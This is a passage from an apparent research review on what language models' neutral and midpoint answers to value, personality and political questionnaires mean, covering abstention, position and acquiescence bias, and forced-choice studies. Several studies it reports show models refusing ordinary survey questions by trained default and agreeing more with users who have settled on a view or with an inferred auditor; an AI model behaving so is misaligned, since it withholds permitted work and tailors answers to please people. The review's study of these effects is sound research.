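If neutral answers are accurate, they should be most common where a model's preferences are weakest. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on this. It covers 24 models and 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy, justice and creativity. The values come from LitmusValues, an earlier framework whose developers drew on the published principles of Anthropic and OpenAI.

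Each model first compared the values in the abstract, answering five differently worded questions for every pair about which value should generally take priority when the two conflict. In the version that allowed neutral answers, the model could choose either value, give them equal weight, or answer "It depends / I cannot decide."

The models then chose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas, such as one faced by an AI system monitoring a clinical trial. Another language model had already labelled the values behind each action, such as truthfulness for reporting a lie and care for letting it stand to save a life. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for the values behind the other. The researchers used these wins and losses to calculate Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, and ordered the 16 values for each model by rating.

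When models could abstain from the abstract comparisons, they did so between 48% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. They also abstained in different ways. Qwen3 8B mostly answered that it depends, while Gemma 3 4B answered "equal" about 70% of the time. In the dilemmas, the Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models usually still picked an action, while the small Mistral models abstained almost every time.

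Mahajan and colleagues compared the two rankings of each model with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

| Abstract comparisons | Dilemmas | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Model must choose | Model must choose | Very different from model to model; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Model may abstain | Model must choose | Markedly higher overall; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
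| Model may abstain | Model may abstain | Near zero or negative for many models |

The increase in the second row is good evidence that many neutral answers reflect weak preferences. When a model with no real priority between privacy and respect is forced to pick one, the choice adds noise to its ranking. Letting it abstain removes that noise. If the "it depends" answers had instead masked strong priorities, the forced choices on those pairs would have been informative, and losing them should have lowered the correlation.

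More capable models also benefited more. When models could abstain only from the abstract comparisons, the correlation between a model's capability and the agreement of its two rankings was 0.58 across 16 models. The other two set-ups showed no clear relation. The moderation explanation may therefore fit strong models better than weak ones. However, 16 models is a small sample, and the relation was weaker and not significant by another common measure.

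This conclusion is limited because Mahajan and colleagues dropped the neutral answers before they ranked the values. The ranking for a model with a neutrality rate of 90% was therefore based on a tenth of its answers, and a value could rank high because the model had compared it decisively only with unimportant ones. They also attribute the collapse in the third row to the dropped answers, which left too few choices in the dilemmas to order 16 values. This is reasonable, but it means we can learn little about the models' priorities from the third row. The high neutrality rate in the dilemmas is also ambiguous, since the models could have found the cases balanced or avoided hard decisions regardless of the details.

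GPT-4o-mini, a small model, sorted the replies into the four types and may have misclassified some. For example, a reply that picks a value and then adds that context matters could fit two of them. All five questions also listed "it depends" last, the position that the nine models in Rupprecht and colleagues' study favoured. And because the option combined "it depends" with "I cannot decide", a model with a detailed view of when privacy matters gave the same answer as a model with no view.

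A neutral answer may not indicate a weak preference. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) measured social bias with and without an option such as "Prefer not to answer". The option rarely changed the models' underlying preferences by more than 5 percentage points, and how often a model chose it poorly predicted how biased the model was. A model can therefore abstain often and still consistently favor one side when it does answer.

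Researchers could test the link more directly by forcing a choice on the pairs where a model abstained, repeating each pair several times in both orders and in different words. If the model has no priority, its choices should be much less consistent on those pairs than on the ones it decided without being forced. Adding details to the same pairs would then show whether the model abstained because its choice depends on context or because it has no view.

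### Swiss questionnaires and Swiss referendums

Politics allows a different check, because parties take public positions on specific proposals. A model with moderate views should side with centrist parties when it votes. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compares models' answers to a political questionnaire with their votes on real referendums in Switzerland, where citizens vote on national proposals several times a year.

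The questionnaire was Smartvote, which Swiss voters use to find candidates who share their opinions. It has 75 policy questions and four possible answers, from "yes" to "no", with no midpoint. Barmettler gave it to 72 models in German and kept the 66 that answered enough questions. He compared them with 184 members of parliament who had also filled it in. All 66 models were to the left of the average member. They generally agreed most with the left-wing parties and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party.

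He then gave nine leading models the official information on 48 referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026 and asked them to vote yes or no. He did this in German, French, Italian and Romansh, with three amounts of detail. The main comparison used the short summary in German. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of these questions, which left eight models.

The models' lean to the left disappeared on the referendums. Barmettler measured the lean by ordering the six main parties from left to right and correlating that order with how much each model agreed with them. A negative correlation means that agreement falls toward the right. The average for the eight models was −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referendums. On average, the models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the Centre party on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referendums.

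One rival explanation is that some models tend to vote no whatever the proposal. Grok 4.20 voted no on 94% of the referendums and Mistral Large on 83%. Both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Grok, for example, rejected 91% of the proposals where yes was the progressive vote and 94% of those where it was the conservative vote. According to Barmettler, left-wing parties disproportionately recommended change in these referendums. A model that rejected every proposal would therefore agree less with the left than with the centre and the right, even if it had no political views.

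This accounts for two models, but the other six voted yes between 45% and 65% of the time. For some of them, a more serious problem is that they may remember the results. GPT-5.4 voted with the Swiss majority on 98% of the proposals, and news reports of the results were probably in its training data. Barmettler argues that memory can't explain the shift, because knowing a result doesn't determine which party a vote will match. But memory would explain the shift if centrist parties were on the winning side more often than others, as one would expect where majorities decide. His better argument is that models matched the results about as well on referendums held after their release, though the samples were small, with only eight such votes each for Llama 4 Maverick and Command A.

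The models also differed in how well they met the consistency requirement. GPT-5.4 gave the same vote in all four languages on 98% of the referendums and Claude Opus 4.6 on 94%, compared with 58% for Llama 4 Maverick and 50% for Mistral Large. A model that votes differently in Italian and German on the same proposal doesn't have a stable view of it, whatever its average. GPT-5.4 and Claude are more likely to hold moderate views, but GPT-5.4's consistency could also come from memory.

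Barmettler suggests that models agree with progressive principles in the abstract and become more cautious when a proposal has specific costs. But his questionnaire was fairly concrete. One question asked about a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, and the prompts included arguments for and against each proposal, which the short referendum summaries did not. The two sets of proposals also differed, so part of the shift may come from which issues reached the ballot. Giving a model the same proposals first as statements to rate and then as referendums would remove this problem.

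Since neither format had a midpoint, the study can't show what a midpoint answer would have meant. But it does show what moderate views look like in behaviour. A centrist voter takes a side on every proposal, sometimes with the left and sometimes with the right. If a model rated political statements 3 and then voted this way, consistently across languages and on proposals it could not have memorised, there would be good reason to call it moderate.

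Models do not always come out as centrist when they vote on real proposals. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) asked mostly small, older models, such as Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, to vote on thousands of motions from three parliaments. They compared the models' votes with the parties' votes and placed the models on the centre-left in the Netherlands, close to the main progressive parties in Norway, and between the moderate left and the centre in Spain. They did not also give the models a questionnaire, so it is unknown whether the models would have seemed less moderate when responding to abstract statements.

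## The artefact explanation: middle scores without neutral answers

A model can get a middle score on a questionnaire without giving any neutral answers. If it habitually picks high numbers or the last option, whatever the statement is, scoring can turn those answers into a 3. According to the artefact explanation, many of the middle scores in studies of language models arise this way. The most detailed evidence comes from Meyer and colleagues, who gave 56 models a set of personality and risk-taking tests that large samples of people had also taken.

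### Separating a trait from a habit

The method relies on reverse-keyed items. An anxious person agrees with "I worry about things" and disagrees with "I keep my cool", but someone who simply likes high numbers agrees with both. Meyer and colleagues express this as an equation for respondent i's answer to item j:

x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij

Here m is the midpoint of the scale and θ is the respondent's level of the trait. The key k is +1 for an ordinary (forward-keyed) item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The bias b is the respondent's tendency to choose high numbers, or low ones if b is negative, and ε is noise.

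Over many items the noise averages out. On a five-point scale, the average answer to the forward-keyed items, F, is then about θ + b, and the average answer to the reverse-keyed items, R, is about 6 − θ + b. Solving for the two unknowns gives

θ = 3 + (F − R)/2 and b = (F + R)/2 − 3.

| Respondent | F | R | Trait estimate | Bias estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the trait and no bias | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
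| Answers 4 to everything | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Answers 3 to everything | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Answers at random | about 3 | about 3 | about 3 | about 0 |

A respondent who answers 4 to everything gets a trait estimate of 3 + (4 − 4)/2 = 3, the same as one who always chooses the midpoint. Only the bias estimate distinguishes them, and most studies don't report one.

Such a respondent's score depends entirely on how the questionnaire's items are keyed. With ordinary scoring, a model that always answers 4 scores 4 if the items are all forward-keyed and 2 if they are all reverse-keyed. The neuroticism scale that Meyer and colleagues used has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items, so this model would score 3.1 and look almost perfectly average.

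### The forward-reverse test

The equation also provides a test of whether respondents differ mainly in the trait or in bias. The correlation between F and R will be negative if they differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in bias. Meyer and colleagues calculated this correlation for the five traits in the 300-item personality inventory, presenting each item to the models in a fresh conversation.

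| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 models | +0.73 | +0.64 | +0.81 | +0.61 | +0.68 |
| 20,993 people | −0.73 | −0.74 | −0.75 | −0.69 | −0.82 |

The covariance of F and R is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait, so bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the two variances combined, where ρ is the correlation between F and R. This share is between 81% and 90% for the models, depending on the trait, and between 9% and 16% for people. The result doesn't depend on the five models that gave the same number for every item, since the correlations for the other 51 are still between +0.55 and +0.74.

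Meyer and colleagues then extended the analysis to 29 instruments, adding 24 measures of risk-taking to the five personality traits. Some of these measures were questionnaires and others were choices between gambles, where a preference for the label "B" can look like risk-seeking if B is always the risky option. They measured how consistently respondents answered the items of each instrument after the usual reverse-scoring. Among models, consistency fell almost linearly as the mix of forward and reverse-keyed items became more even, with a correlation of −0.95, compared with −0.41 among people.

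This makes a standard check on questionnaires misleading for models. Researchers often report Cronbach's alpha, an index of how closely the items of a scale correlate with one another, and treat values above about 0.8 as good. The models' alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96 on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, but fell to around zero or below on evenly mixed ones, reaching −0.52 on one task. So a one-sided questionnaire can give a biased model a clear and apparently reliable profile, while a balanced one gives the same model a score near the middle.

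### Differences between models and bias within one

The 81% to 90% figures describe differences between models. They don't mean that bias produces most of any one model's answers. If ten models were all quite agreeable, with a trait level of exactly 4, and differed only by a bias of up to a tenth of a point in either direction, F and R would rise and fall together perfectly, and bias would account for 100% of the variation. Yet every model would have a clear and accurate score of about 4. Developers train their models toward similar characters, so some of the gap between models and people may reflect how little the models' traits differ.

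Meyer and colleagues also estimated each model's trait and bias separately. The trait estimates clustered near the midpoint for all five traits, while the bias estimates were scattered above and below zero. We would expect this if many models had middle scores because their habits cancelled out.

Personas give a different result. In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's first workplace survey, forward and reverse-keyed answers were negatively correlated within each of the 31 models they checked, just as in people. Each correlation was across employees played by the same model. The employees differ in their attitudes while the model's bias stays roughly the same, so the trait dominates in the equation.

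That survey also limits how much the artefact can explain. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that the models agreed with statements in general slightly more than the employees did, by about a quarter of the employees' standard deviation. The excess of midpoint answers was much larger, and it came from the models actually answering "3", not from a scoring rule.

### How correcting for order produces a middle score

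Random answers also average to the middle, so a model that gives them can seem to share the views of moderate people. Wightman and colleagues show that, on their similarity measure, a model answering at random is expected to score as less similar to people whose answers lie further from the midpoint.

Correcting for a strong position bias can produce the same average. Many models favour the last option in a list, so researchers usually ask each question again with the options reversed and average the two answers. A model that always picks the last option answers 5 in one order and 1 in the other, which gives (5 + 1)/2 = 3. The correction removes the position bias, but these answers depended only on position, so the researcher has learned nothing about the model's view.

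*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) found this in 43 older models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The researchers gave each model 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a census questionnaire, and read the probabilities it assigned to each answer. All of the models favoured the label "A", especially the smaller ones. In one illustration, a model asked whether a person has given birth in the past year gives "A" a probability of about 0.8, whether "A" stands for yes or no. Averaging over the two orders gives yes and no a probability of about half each.

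When averaged over many orders, base models' answers were close to uniformly random on every question. Post-trained models' answers varied more from question to question, but were still closer to random than to the American population's. GPT-4 came closest to people, but its answers were nearer to the census answers than to random ones on only 6 of the 25 questions.

Census questions about sex or health insurance have little to do with values, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a similar pattern in opinion surveys, including the World Values Survey. The models appeared to agree most with whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers. This gives a simple explanation for a 2023 finding by Santurkar and colleagues that base models' opinions were closest to those of low-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans. Within their categories, these groups' answers were closest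 to random, so a model with no political views could appear moderate.

Answers that depend on position can still carry information about a model's values. As in Buchanan and Foster's investment experiment, position may decide the answer only when the model values the options about equally. A researcher can test this by checking whether position still decides the answer when one option should clearly win. The test requires keeping the answers from each order separate.

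### Agreement, the word "no" and misread statements

Researchers disagree about which way models lean. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found that early chat models agreed with items too much. They subtracted the average flipped score on reverse-keyed items from the average score on forward-keyed ones, which gives twice the bias b in the equation above. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 scored 1.5 and GPT-4 scored 0.6, while the average among about a million people was close to zero. GPT-4's score was higher than that of 89% of people.

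Two years later, Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, reported that models lean toward "no". He gave five models classification questions about legal texts. The neutral version offered two labels, such as "Valid" and "Void", and other versions asked "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" He concluded that the models favour the word "no" in English, whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

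Braun's own English counts don't fit this conclusion well. He compares the number of "no" answers in each version with how often the model chose the second label in the neutral version, but in the "disagree" version, "no" stands for the first label. Combining the "agree" and "disagree" versions gives a fairer check. A model that followed the content would answer "no" to one of the two questions about each text, so 50% of its answers would be "no".

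| Model | "No" to "Do you agree?" | "No" to "Do you disagree?" | "No" in both versions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,115 | 1,390 | 37% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1,978 | 734 | 40% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 837 | 1,605 | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2,105 | 269 | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 1,977 | 1,476 | 51% |

By this count, four of the models leaned toward "yes" and GPT-4o hardly leaned either way. Models did accept the first label less often in both versions, perhaps because the neutral version had favoured it by listing it first.

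The lean toward "yes" isn't certain either, because a model that overlooked the "dis" in "disagree" would produce similar counts. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found signs of such misreading in their October study of decision models, which return a probability for each answer. Several of these models agreed too much with reverse-keyed statements while answering forward-keyed ones much as people did. The most extreme was Microsoft-Decision-1, whose average answer to "I usually resist new ideas" was 3.86, compared with 1.86 among the employees.

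The equation can't distinguish misreading from a tendency to choose high numbers. If a model has a trait level of 4 but treats reverse-keyed statements as forward-keyed, it will answer 4 to everything and get a trait estimate of 3, which hides its real position. To test whether trouble with negation could explain their results, Meyer and colleagues left out the reverse-keyed items that contained a negation, and the correlations hardly changed. Misread negations are therefore an unlikely cause in their data, though a model could also misjudge a reversed statement that contains no negation.

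The direction of the lean also varies with the model and the wording. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some current models strongly favour "yes" and others "no". *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) asked 16 models whether an action was wise, and then whether it was unwise or a mistake. Seven models kept the same stance under all three reversed wordings, while four, including three Qwen3.5 models, switched sides under all three.

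Newer models respond differently from older ones when a user seeks agreement. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* compared neutral questions, such as "Is Luna the better choice?", with statements ending in "right?" In five of six model families, the oldest releases agreed with the "right?" statements about as often as with the neutral questions or slightly more, while the newest agreed less. Part of the older models' extra agreement was a habit of answering "yes", since much of it disappeared when the answer options were letters instead of "yes" and "no". But when users said they had already settled on an option, 105 of the 106 models, old and new, agreed more often, by 24 points on average.

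Meyer and colleagues also found biases in both directions, and argue that this counts against a common cause in post-training, because a model trained to please its users should agree too much and some of theirs agreed too little. But they tested only post-trained models, so their results don't show whether the biases existed before post-training. Averaging a model that agrees with everything and one that disagrees with everything will also give a neutral score, even on a questionnaire with no reverse-keyed items.

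### What remains in more capable models

The small size of most of the 56 models does not clearly explain these results. Forty-six had downloadable weights and between 1 and 70 billion parameters. Among these, bias declined only slightly with size, and the decline was not statistically significant for any of the five traits.

The other ten were proprietary models, including three Claude and three GPT-5.4 models, and they were clearly less biased. Meyer and colleagues averaged the size of the bias, ignoring its direction, over the instruments with enough items of both kinds. The average was 0.48 for the open-weight models and 0.23 for the proprietary ones, compared with 0.09 for the average human. They conclude that capability reduces the bias without eliminating it, and that even the leading models have unstable profiles.

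The human figure of 0.09 makes the remaining gap look larger than it is. It comes from answers averaged over many people, so one person's tendency to agree cancels another's tendency to disagree. On the personality inventory, the proprietary models were about as biased as the typical individual on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and roughly twice as biased on openness and extraversion. These comparisons are rough because they include only ten proprietary models.

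Bias also depended on the subject, averaging 0.51 across all the models on the risk instruments and 0.30 on the personality ones. Meyer and colleagues suggest this is because training data contains more about personality tests and how people answer them. If so, we might expect less bias on famous value questionnaires than on obscure ones, but the study included no value questionnaires.

### The missing term for the midpoint

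The equation has a term for favouring one end of the scale but none for favouring the middle. A model that answers 3 to everything gets a trait estimate of 3 and a bias estimate of 0, and so does a model that reads every item carefully and has a moderate level of the trait. The method would therefore fail to detect a habit of choosing the middle, which is the habit that makes neutral answers hard to interpret.

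The same gap affects models that merely shrink their answers toward the centre. Suppose a model's true trait level is 5, but central tendency bias leads it to answer 4 to forward-keyed items and 2 to reverse-keyed ones. Its trait estimate is 3 + (4 − 2)/2 = 4 and its estimated bias is zero, the same as for an unbiased respondent whose true level is 4.

Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their equation leaves out midpoint and extreme responding, and note that estimating these would require a more demanding questionnaire design. This omission makes their finding that trait estimates cluster near the midpoint less conclusive. For models with a large bias estimate, response habits that cancel out are a good explanation of the middle score. For models with little bias, which include some of the most capable, a score near 3 could come from a moderate trait or from overuse of the midpoint.

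### The same test on moral questions

The closest equivalent on value questions is *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026). Huang tested ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 20 moral dilemmas, each a choice between following a moral rule and breaking it for the greater good. In separate conversations, the models rated how acceptable each course of action was, with varying scales and wordings. Huang subtracted one rating from the other to get a stance between −1 and +1. A habit of giving high numbers cancels out in this subtraction, just as it does in the trait estimate.

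Every model's stances were spread across the whole range from −1 to +1, and the results typically varied by only 0.10 to 0.21 between equivalent versions of the ratings. So current models have positions on these questions that remain after correcting for bias. The results aren't directly comparable with the personality study, because Huang compared each model's answers across dilemmas rather than comparing models with one another. The models also ranked the dilemmas in broadly similar ways, which would make differences in bias stand out in a comparison between models.

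Yes-or-no questions about the same dilemmas gave much worse results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a fairly recent model, was tested with reasoning turned off and tended to answer "no" both when asked whether it approved of an action and when asked whether it opposed it. Its inconsistency was 0.91 on Huang's scale, where 1 is the maximum. Averaging the two answers would therefore put its stance at most 0.09 from neutral on the average dilemma. This near-neutral score would be an artefact of the question format, because the same model had clear stances in the ratings, close to those of the other models.

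With reasoning turned on, most of that inconsistency disappeared. The newest models, however, were not reliably the least biased. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna gave nearly consistent answers to the approving and opposing questions, so it would have passed the usual check. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and varied their order, he found a marked bias toward the affirmative verdict.

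Oh and Demberg (2025) raise a similar problem with earlier moral tests in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*. They found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' answers, and conclude that previous findings about models' moral judgments do not hold. Not all differences between models are noise, though. *Machine individuality* (2026) analysed models' ratings of words on 14 dimensions, one of them morality. After accounting for what the models had in common and each model's general tendency, between 4.8% and 34.0% of the variation came from how particular models rated particular words.

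The forward-reverse test treats agreeing or disagreeing with both of two opposite statements as a bias. This would be more of a problem for value questionnaires than for personality ones, because with values such answers can be reasonable. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out that someone who agrees that a person should do something must reject the claim that they should not, but that rejecting one claim doesn't require accepting the other. Someone who thinks the act is optional can reject both.

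Political moderates are in the same position. A person who thinks taxes on the rich are about right will disagree with both "The rich pay too much tax" and "The rich pay too little tax". If she answers 2 to each, the equation gives her a trait estimate of 3 and a bias of −1, the same profile as someone who disagrees out of habit. A researcher who relied on the test alone would dismiss a real moderate view as an artefact.

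## Whether removing the middle option uncovers a leaning or creates one

When a model rates a statement 3 out of 5, a researcher can remove the 3 from the scale, or forbid the model to decline, and see how it answers. The four explanations for neutral answers predict different results.

| Explanation of the neutral answer | Expected answer when the model has to choose |
|---|---|
| Satisficing | A stable leaning, because the model now has to do the work it skipped |
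| Training | A trained default, such as another refusal or a cautious "no" |
| Moderation | Mild answers that split almost evenly between the two sides |
| Artefact | An answer that follows the order, labels or wording of the options |

These predictions overlap in practice. A model that can't use the middle option as a shortcut can take another, such as picking the last option. Training may also have hidden a real leaning, and removing the middle option would then reveal it, as the satisficing explanation predicts. But an answer that changes with the order of the options can't be a leaning, so the first step is to measure how stable forced answers are.

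### The Political Compass Test with and without force

Röttger and colleagues examined this in January 2024, using models that are now very old. Ten of the 12 articles in their review had used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the quiz's four answers. One article described such prompting as giving the model freedom to show its inherent biases. Röttger and colleagues object that researchers shouldn't draw conclusions from a side the model takes only when forced.

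The study tested four prompts that pushed models to choose an option, each more forceful than the last. Mistral 7B v0.1 gave a valid answer every time under all four, and the two GPT-3.5 models did so for at least 81% of the propositions. The Llama 2 models followed plain instructions to choose, but stopped when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job. Both GPT-4 models gave few or no valid answers under any of the prompts.

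The rest of the study therefore covers only two compliant models, Mistral 7B v0.1 and one version of GPT-3.5. The researchers gave each model ten paraphrases of the multiple-choice prompt, which differed only in phrases such as "your view" and "your thoughts". They also gave it ten open-ended prompts, such as a request to write a blog post about the proposition, and had GPT-4 classify the replies as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. The table shows how many of the 62 propositions got contradictory answers.

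| Comparison | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Between paraphrases of the multiple-choice prompt | 23 | 14 |
| Between paraphrases of the open-ended prompt | 13 | 10 |
| Between the usual multiple-choice answer and the usual open-ended answer | 19 | 23 |

GPT-3.5, for instance, agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its thoughts, and disagreed when it asked for its view. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass under every paraphrase, but their positions within it moved farther than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the quiz's 2020 chart.

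The last row of the table compares two ways of forcing an answer, rather than forced answers with free ones, because the open-ended prompts also told the model to take a clear stance. All 42 changes in that row went from agreement to disagreement, which looks more like a response habit than a change in political views. Of the 200 open-ended replies that the researchers sampled and checked by hand, 79% disagreed with the proposition.

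### Newer models on the same test

In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. They varied the language, instructions, answer labels and answer order, and sampled 300 combinations for each model at each of three levels of numerical precision. They read the probabilities each model gave to the four answer labels and rescaled them to add up to 100%.

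This rescaling forces a choice even when the prompt doesn't require one. Suppose a model gives "agree" a probability of 6%, "disagree" 2%, and nearly all the rest to the opening words of a refusal. After rescaling, its probability of agreeing appears to be 75%.

Debevc and colleagues also worked out how the quiz scores each answer by submitting 372 random sets of answers to its website. Under their reconstruction, a model that always picked the first answer listed would score more than four points from the centre on the social axis, which runs from −10 to +10. They therefore reversed the order of the answers, the labels, or both, and averaged the results, so that a model choosing by position alone would score at the centre.

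They then counted how often a model's most likely answer moved it toward the libertarian left, the direction earlier studies had reported. This would happen 50% of the time for a model whose answers didn't depend on the propositions.

| Model | Economic propositions | Social propositions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 65% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 70% |
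| Qwen 3 4B | 55% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 67% | 69% |

For the smallest model, removing the neutral answer uncovered no leaning. Its score was near the centre of the compass, but its answers had no consistent direction, as the artefact explanation predicts. The larger models had a real lean by this measure, since neither position nor a habit of agreeing could have produced it. But the figure of about 70% is an average, so it could come from a model that always takes the left-libertarian side on the same 70% of propositions, or from one that wavers on every proposition and takes that side about 70% of the time.

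When the researchers told Gemma 3 27B to answer as a centrist, it chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on 21% of the economic propositions, down from 61%. But 64% of its answers still leaned left, compared with 71% before. The instruction mostly made the answers milder without changing which side they took. On a scale with a midpoint, many of these mild answers might have been neutral.

Qwen 3 models also scored about 1.9 points further left and 1.5 points more libertarian when they wrote out their reasoning before choosing a label than when they chose one directly. Röttger and colleagues had earlier found that open-ended answers shifted the economic score to the right. The Qwen comparison used only 12 matched prompts per model, so it is weak evidence of the direction of the shift, but it confirms that the two formats aren't interchangeable.

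Forced answers may also be unstable because they depend partly on the model's guess about who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six frontier models on the compass quiz and two sets of Pew Research Center questions. All six leaned left on all three. When the prompt introduced the person asking as a conservative Republican, the results shifted considerably, even though the questions and answer options were the same.

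### Leanings that appear without force

If forcing models to take a side created the political lean, the lean should disappear when they are free to stay neutral. Tam suspects that it would, but several recent results suggest that it remains.

Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked five chatbot configurations, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini Flash 3.6, to score the long-term effects of 40 actions by American presidents from −5 to +5. The chatbots could answer zero, but they mostly took sides, and usually the same ones. Over 30 days, when two different configurations scored the same action on the same day, their scores had opposite signs in only 4.3% of comparisons. The Claude models contradicted themselves in under 1% of cases, and Gemini did so in almost 4%.

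Every configuration gave positive average scores to the Obama and Biden administrations and negative ones to both Trump administrations. These averages are a poor measure of political leaning, because Vasilyev chose the actions with the help of Claude Opus 5 and asked about consequences rather than opinions. He also repeated the request in a new chat whenever a chatbot refused. The study shows that current models can give stable judgments when a midpoint is available, but because he used a single wording, it does not show that the judgments would stay the same if the questions were reworded. The judgments were not fully stable even with that wording, since Opus 5 answered markedly more neutrally on five days in the week before the release of Opus 5.5, with little or no sign in the interface that anything had changed.

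*PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models with role-play instead of a rating scale, using 20 scenarios of four stages each. Seven models leaned left, and no model's average moved by more than 8.5 points on a 200-point scale between the first stage and the last. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* also found similar preferences in its social-bias tests whether or not models could abstain, though allowing them to abstain strengthened the measured bias on some datasets and weakened it on others.

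Models' political lean is probably not just a product of forcing them to choose, though its size may be. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) replaced the compass quiz with questions from the World Values Survey and classified models' free-text answers. Barmettler says this line of work shows that the quiz exaggerates the bias.

### Support or oppose, and 0 to 10

A forced choice between "support" and "oppose" may not show the same leaning as a rating scale. If it did, a model that would rate a statement 7 out of 10 would say "support", one that would rate it 3 would say "oppose", and the forced choice would add a leaning only for models that would rate it in the middle.

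Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this with five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3. The models answered as people described in profiles based on an American survey. They rated 210 value statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", from 0 to 10, and also answered "yes" or "no" to whether they supported each statement, using the same profiles in both formats. The researchers counted ratings above 5 as support and assigned 5s at random.

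Support fell from 74.5% on the scale to 60.7% when the models answered "yes" or "no". It also fell when they answered with numbers, to 65.7% with 1 for support and 0 for opposition, and to 58.7% with the numbers swapped, so the word "no" can't be the whole explanation.

In principle, the 5s could account for the 13.8-point fall in support. Half of them already counted as opposition, so if all of them became "no", support would fall by half their share of the ratings. For a fall that large, 5s would have to make up at least 28% of the ratings.

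The second experiment rules this out for a different task. The models judged whether 213 news headlines were positive or negative, using a scale from 1 to 6, which has no middle option. They rated 39.9% of the headlines on the positive side of the scale, but called only 24.6% positive when choosing between two neutral labels, K and L. Some headlines must have switched sides merely because the format changed.

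The wording of the question mattered even more. The models answered "yes" 23.2% of the time when they had to say whether a headline was positive, but answered "no" 59.3% of the time when asked whether the same headlines were negative, which implies that most were positive. Bernardelle and colleagues cite another 2025 study that found models more reluctant to say "yes" than "no", although the direction of such habits varies between models and tasks. People can differ from models, as in a survey of Honduran households, cited by Lu and colleagues, in which people said "yes" more often when they had only two options.

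A forced answer is a separate measurement with its own biases. If a model rates a statement 3 on a five-point scale and then answers "no" when it has to choose between "yes" and "no", the "no" may reflect a bias of the two-option format, and the 3 may still describe its view better.

### Measuring refusal and direction separately

Researchers can avoid forcing a choice by analyzing separately whether a model answers and what its answer is. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* with item response theory, a family of statistical models that psychologists use to estimate traits from questionnaires in which some questions are more informative than others.

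They collected free-text responses to 105 statements about American economic and social policy. Another language model sorted these into four degrees of agreement and disagreement, plus "prefer not to answer". The first stage estimates the probability that a model declines statement j:

P(decline) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_j(θ − β_j)))

Here θ is the model's general tendency to decline. β_j is the value of θ at which a model declines statement j half the time, and α_j is how sharply the statement separates models that tend to decline from those that don't. The second stage uses only the remaining answers to estimate how far left or right the model is, and it allows the distance between "agree" and "strongly agree" to differ from one statement to another.

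To calibrate the method, Wachter and colleagues fine-tuned a liberal and a conservative version of each of two small or old models. The table shows how often each version declined to answer.

| | Original | Liberal version | Conservative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 92.6% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.0% | 3.5% | 12.6% |

A little extra training removed most of the refusals, which supports the view that they were a trained default. But this result can't show how ChatGPT would have answered without that default, because the same training also taught it the new opinions.

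Wachter and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models are less ideological than other studies suggest. The first stage supports this in that ChatGPT rarely took sides. The second stage is weaker evidence because only about 820 of ChatGPT's 11,025 answers reached it, and these may come mostly from the least controversial statements. The original models also scored between their liberal and conservative versions, but almost any model would score between two deliberately partisan versions of itself.

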